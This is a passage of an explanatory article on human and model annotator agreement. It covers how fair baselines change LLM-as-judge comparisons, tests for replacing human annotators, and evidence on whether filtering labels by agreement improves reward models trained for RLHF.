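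In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), several apparent wins for models over human raters disappear under a fairer comparison. The study covers ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain a change. Its fairer baseline measures how well each human rater matches the median of the other raters. On the commit messages where raters disagreed most about how well the message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, while agreement among individual raters was 0.40. But humans scored 0.57 when each was compared with the median of the others, and the remaining gap could be chance.

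Looking only at disputed items also makes a model seem better than the human labelers, even if it guesses at random. If we select only comparisons on which two researchers disagree, their agreement with each other is zero, but a coin flip matches each of them half the time. *Beyond correlation* (2024) showed this with random labels and concluded that noisy human labels are largely why models seem to approximate the human majority. He et al. later tested the effect with people. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters by 0.43. When they put a held-out human in the model's place and counted summaries as disputed only if the other two raters disagreed, the held-out human "beat" those raters by 0.39 to 0.48. Under the same conditions, GPT-4-turbo's lead was only 0.26 to 0.30.

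Across all items, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each scored significantly below the held-out humans on every criterion in the study. Two systems that combine several AI judgments did about as well as the humans on code readability, but not on most other criteria.

Formal tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator now use more careful standards. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator separately, with an allowance for the model's lower cost, and approves the model if it wins against at least half of them. Omar and colleagues instead replace one of three human labels on each item with the model's label. They approve the model if disagreement among the three labels rises by no more than about 10 percent, after allowing for sampling error.

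On MultiPref, replacing one member of the trio with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the trio's agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to 0.24. Of 201 model-dataset pairings, 35 percent passed with the default prompt and 47 percent passed with each model's best prompt.

Some evidence links passing to accuracy. One of the datasets, of small photos, has known correct answers, and human annotators were right 94 percent of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

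Preferences have no such answer key, so the test can show only that a model preserves what annotators have in common. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group of annotators held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues also accept that no test based on human labels can rule out a bias that the model shares with the annotators. When human agreement is very low, replacing a person with almost anything barely lowers it. A model that answered at random began to pass once chance-corrected agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above. Agreement among OpenAI's researchers was 0.46, well above that threshold.

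A model's consistency with itself isn't a substitute for any of this, because a judge with a firm bias can be very consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges gave the same verdict 86 percent of the time when asked again, but different judges agreed with each other only 76 percent of the time. The paper compares the 86 percent with published rates of agreement between people, but the 76 percent is the proper figure to compare with those rates.

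Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a person and a model disagree. In their study of political science texts, recent language models agreed with the three authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other. When the team clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement rose both among the people and between people and models. The same texts were also difficult for the models and the authors, which makes the evidence stronger than similar agreement rates alone. A model with a large weakness that people don't share would disagree with them on texts they found easy.

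Their argument is a persuasive reason to reexamine disputed labels instead of counting every mismatch as the model's error. It doesn't transfer directly to RLHF, where the task is to choose between outputs and nobody has a codebook for deciding how much a small factual error should count.

### Whether modest agreement makes data unfit for training

Even when labelers agree only 73 percent of the time, a team can mostly make up for random mistakes by collecting more labels. If labelers pick the better output 84 percent of the time, a reward model with enough comparisons can still learn what makes it better. The mistakes shrink each pattern in the labels to 68 percent of its true size, so detecting a faint one takes about 2.2 times as many comparisons (1/0.68²). But when labelers share a mistake, more labels only make the reward model learn it more thoroughly, as happened with copied sentences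 in 2019.

In 2020, OpenAI found that leaving out low-confidence labels, or labels from the labelers who agreed least with others, didn't improve its reward model. Filtering removes information along with noise, and the loss can outweigh the gain.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separated the two effects by keeping the amount of data fixed. Gooding and Mansoor took comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 dataset that more than one person had labeled and made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered the range of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

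The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model benefits from both easy and hard examples. That would explain why the mixed set beat the high-agreement set, but not why it beat the random sample, which also contains a range of agreement. Its lead over the random sample may come from how they picked the comparisons, or from chance.

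Accuracy also wasn't the whole story. The two researchers checked how closely each reward model's scores followed experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
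| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixed set was best for coherence and relevance but much worse than the high-agreement set for factual consistency. A team that mainly wants to avoid invented facts might reasonably prefer comparisons that people agree on.

A newer result comes from a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots built for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the team trained reward models on three versions of the data. One kept only the pairs on which all three agreed, another kept every label, including conflicting ones, and the third kept one randomly chosen label per pair. For the reward model that scores each reply separately, accuracy was:

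| Training data | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on unanimous pairs was no better than training on a single random label, which would cost a third as much to collect. A second type of reward model, which compares the two replies directly, gave similar results. This broadly confirms OpenAI's finding that filtering for agreement isn't worth the cost, at least for goals as subjective as whether a reply is engaging. The paper warns that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement, which fits Gooding and Mansoor's results for factual consistency. The same team kept only high-agreement labels for deciding when a chatbot should generate an image.

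Agreement mattered far more for the test set than for the training data. All three versions of the training data improved accuracy on unanimous pairs by about 4 points, but a team with only one label per test pair would have seen almost no improvement. Noise in training labels can average out over thousands of comparisons, but noise in test labels limits every model's score and hides real differences between models. A project that can get several researchers' labels for only some of its comparisons would benefit most from using them in the test set.

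Some filtering seems to find wrong labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that uses two reward models together to decide whether to keep a label or flip it to the other output. People agreed with 86 percent of the labels it kept and 92 percent of those it flipped, so they judged most of the flipped labels to have been wrong before the flip. With a single older reward model as the filter, those rates were only 69 and 57 percent. These figures don't measure how much training on the filtered labels helps. Correcting wrong labels keeps the comparisons in the dataset, whereas dropping every comparison that people disagree on also discards correct labels on hard ones.
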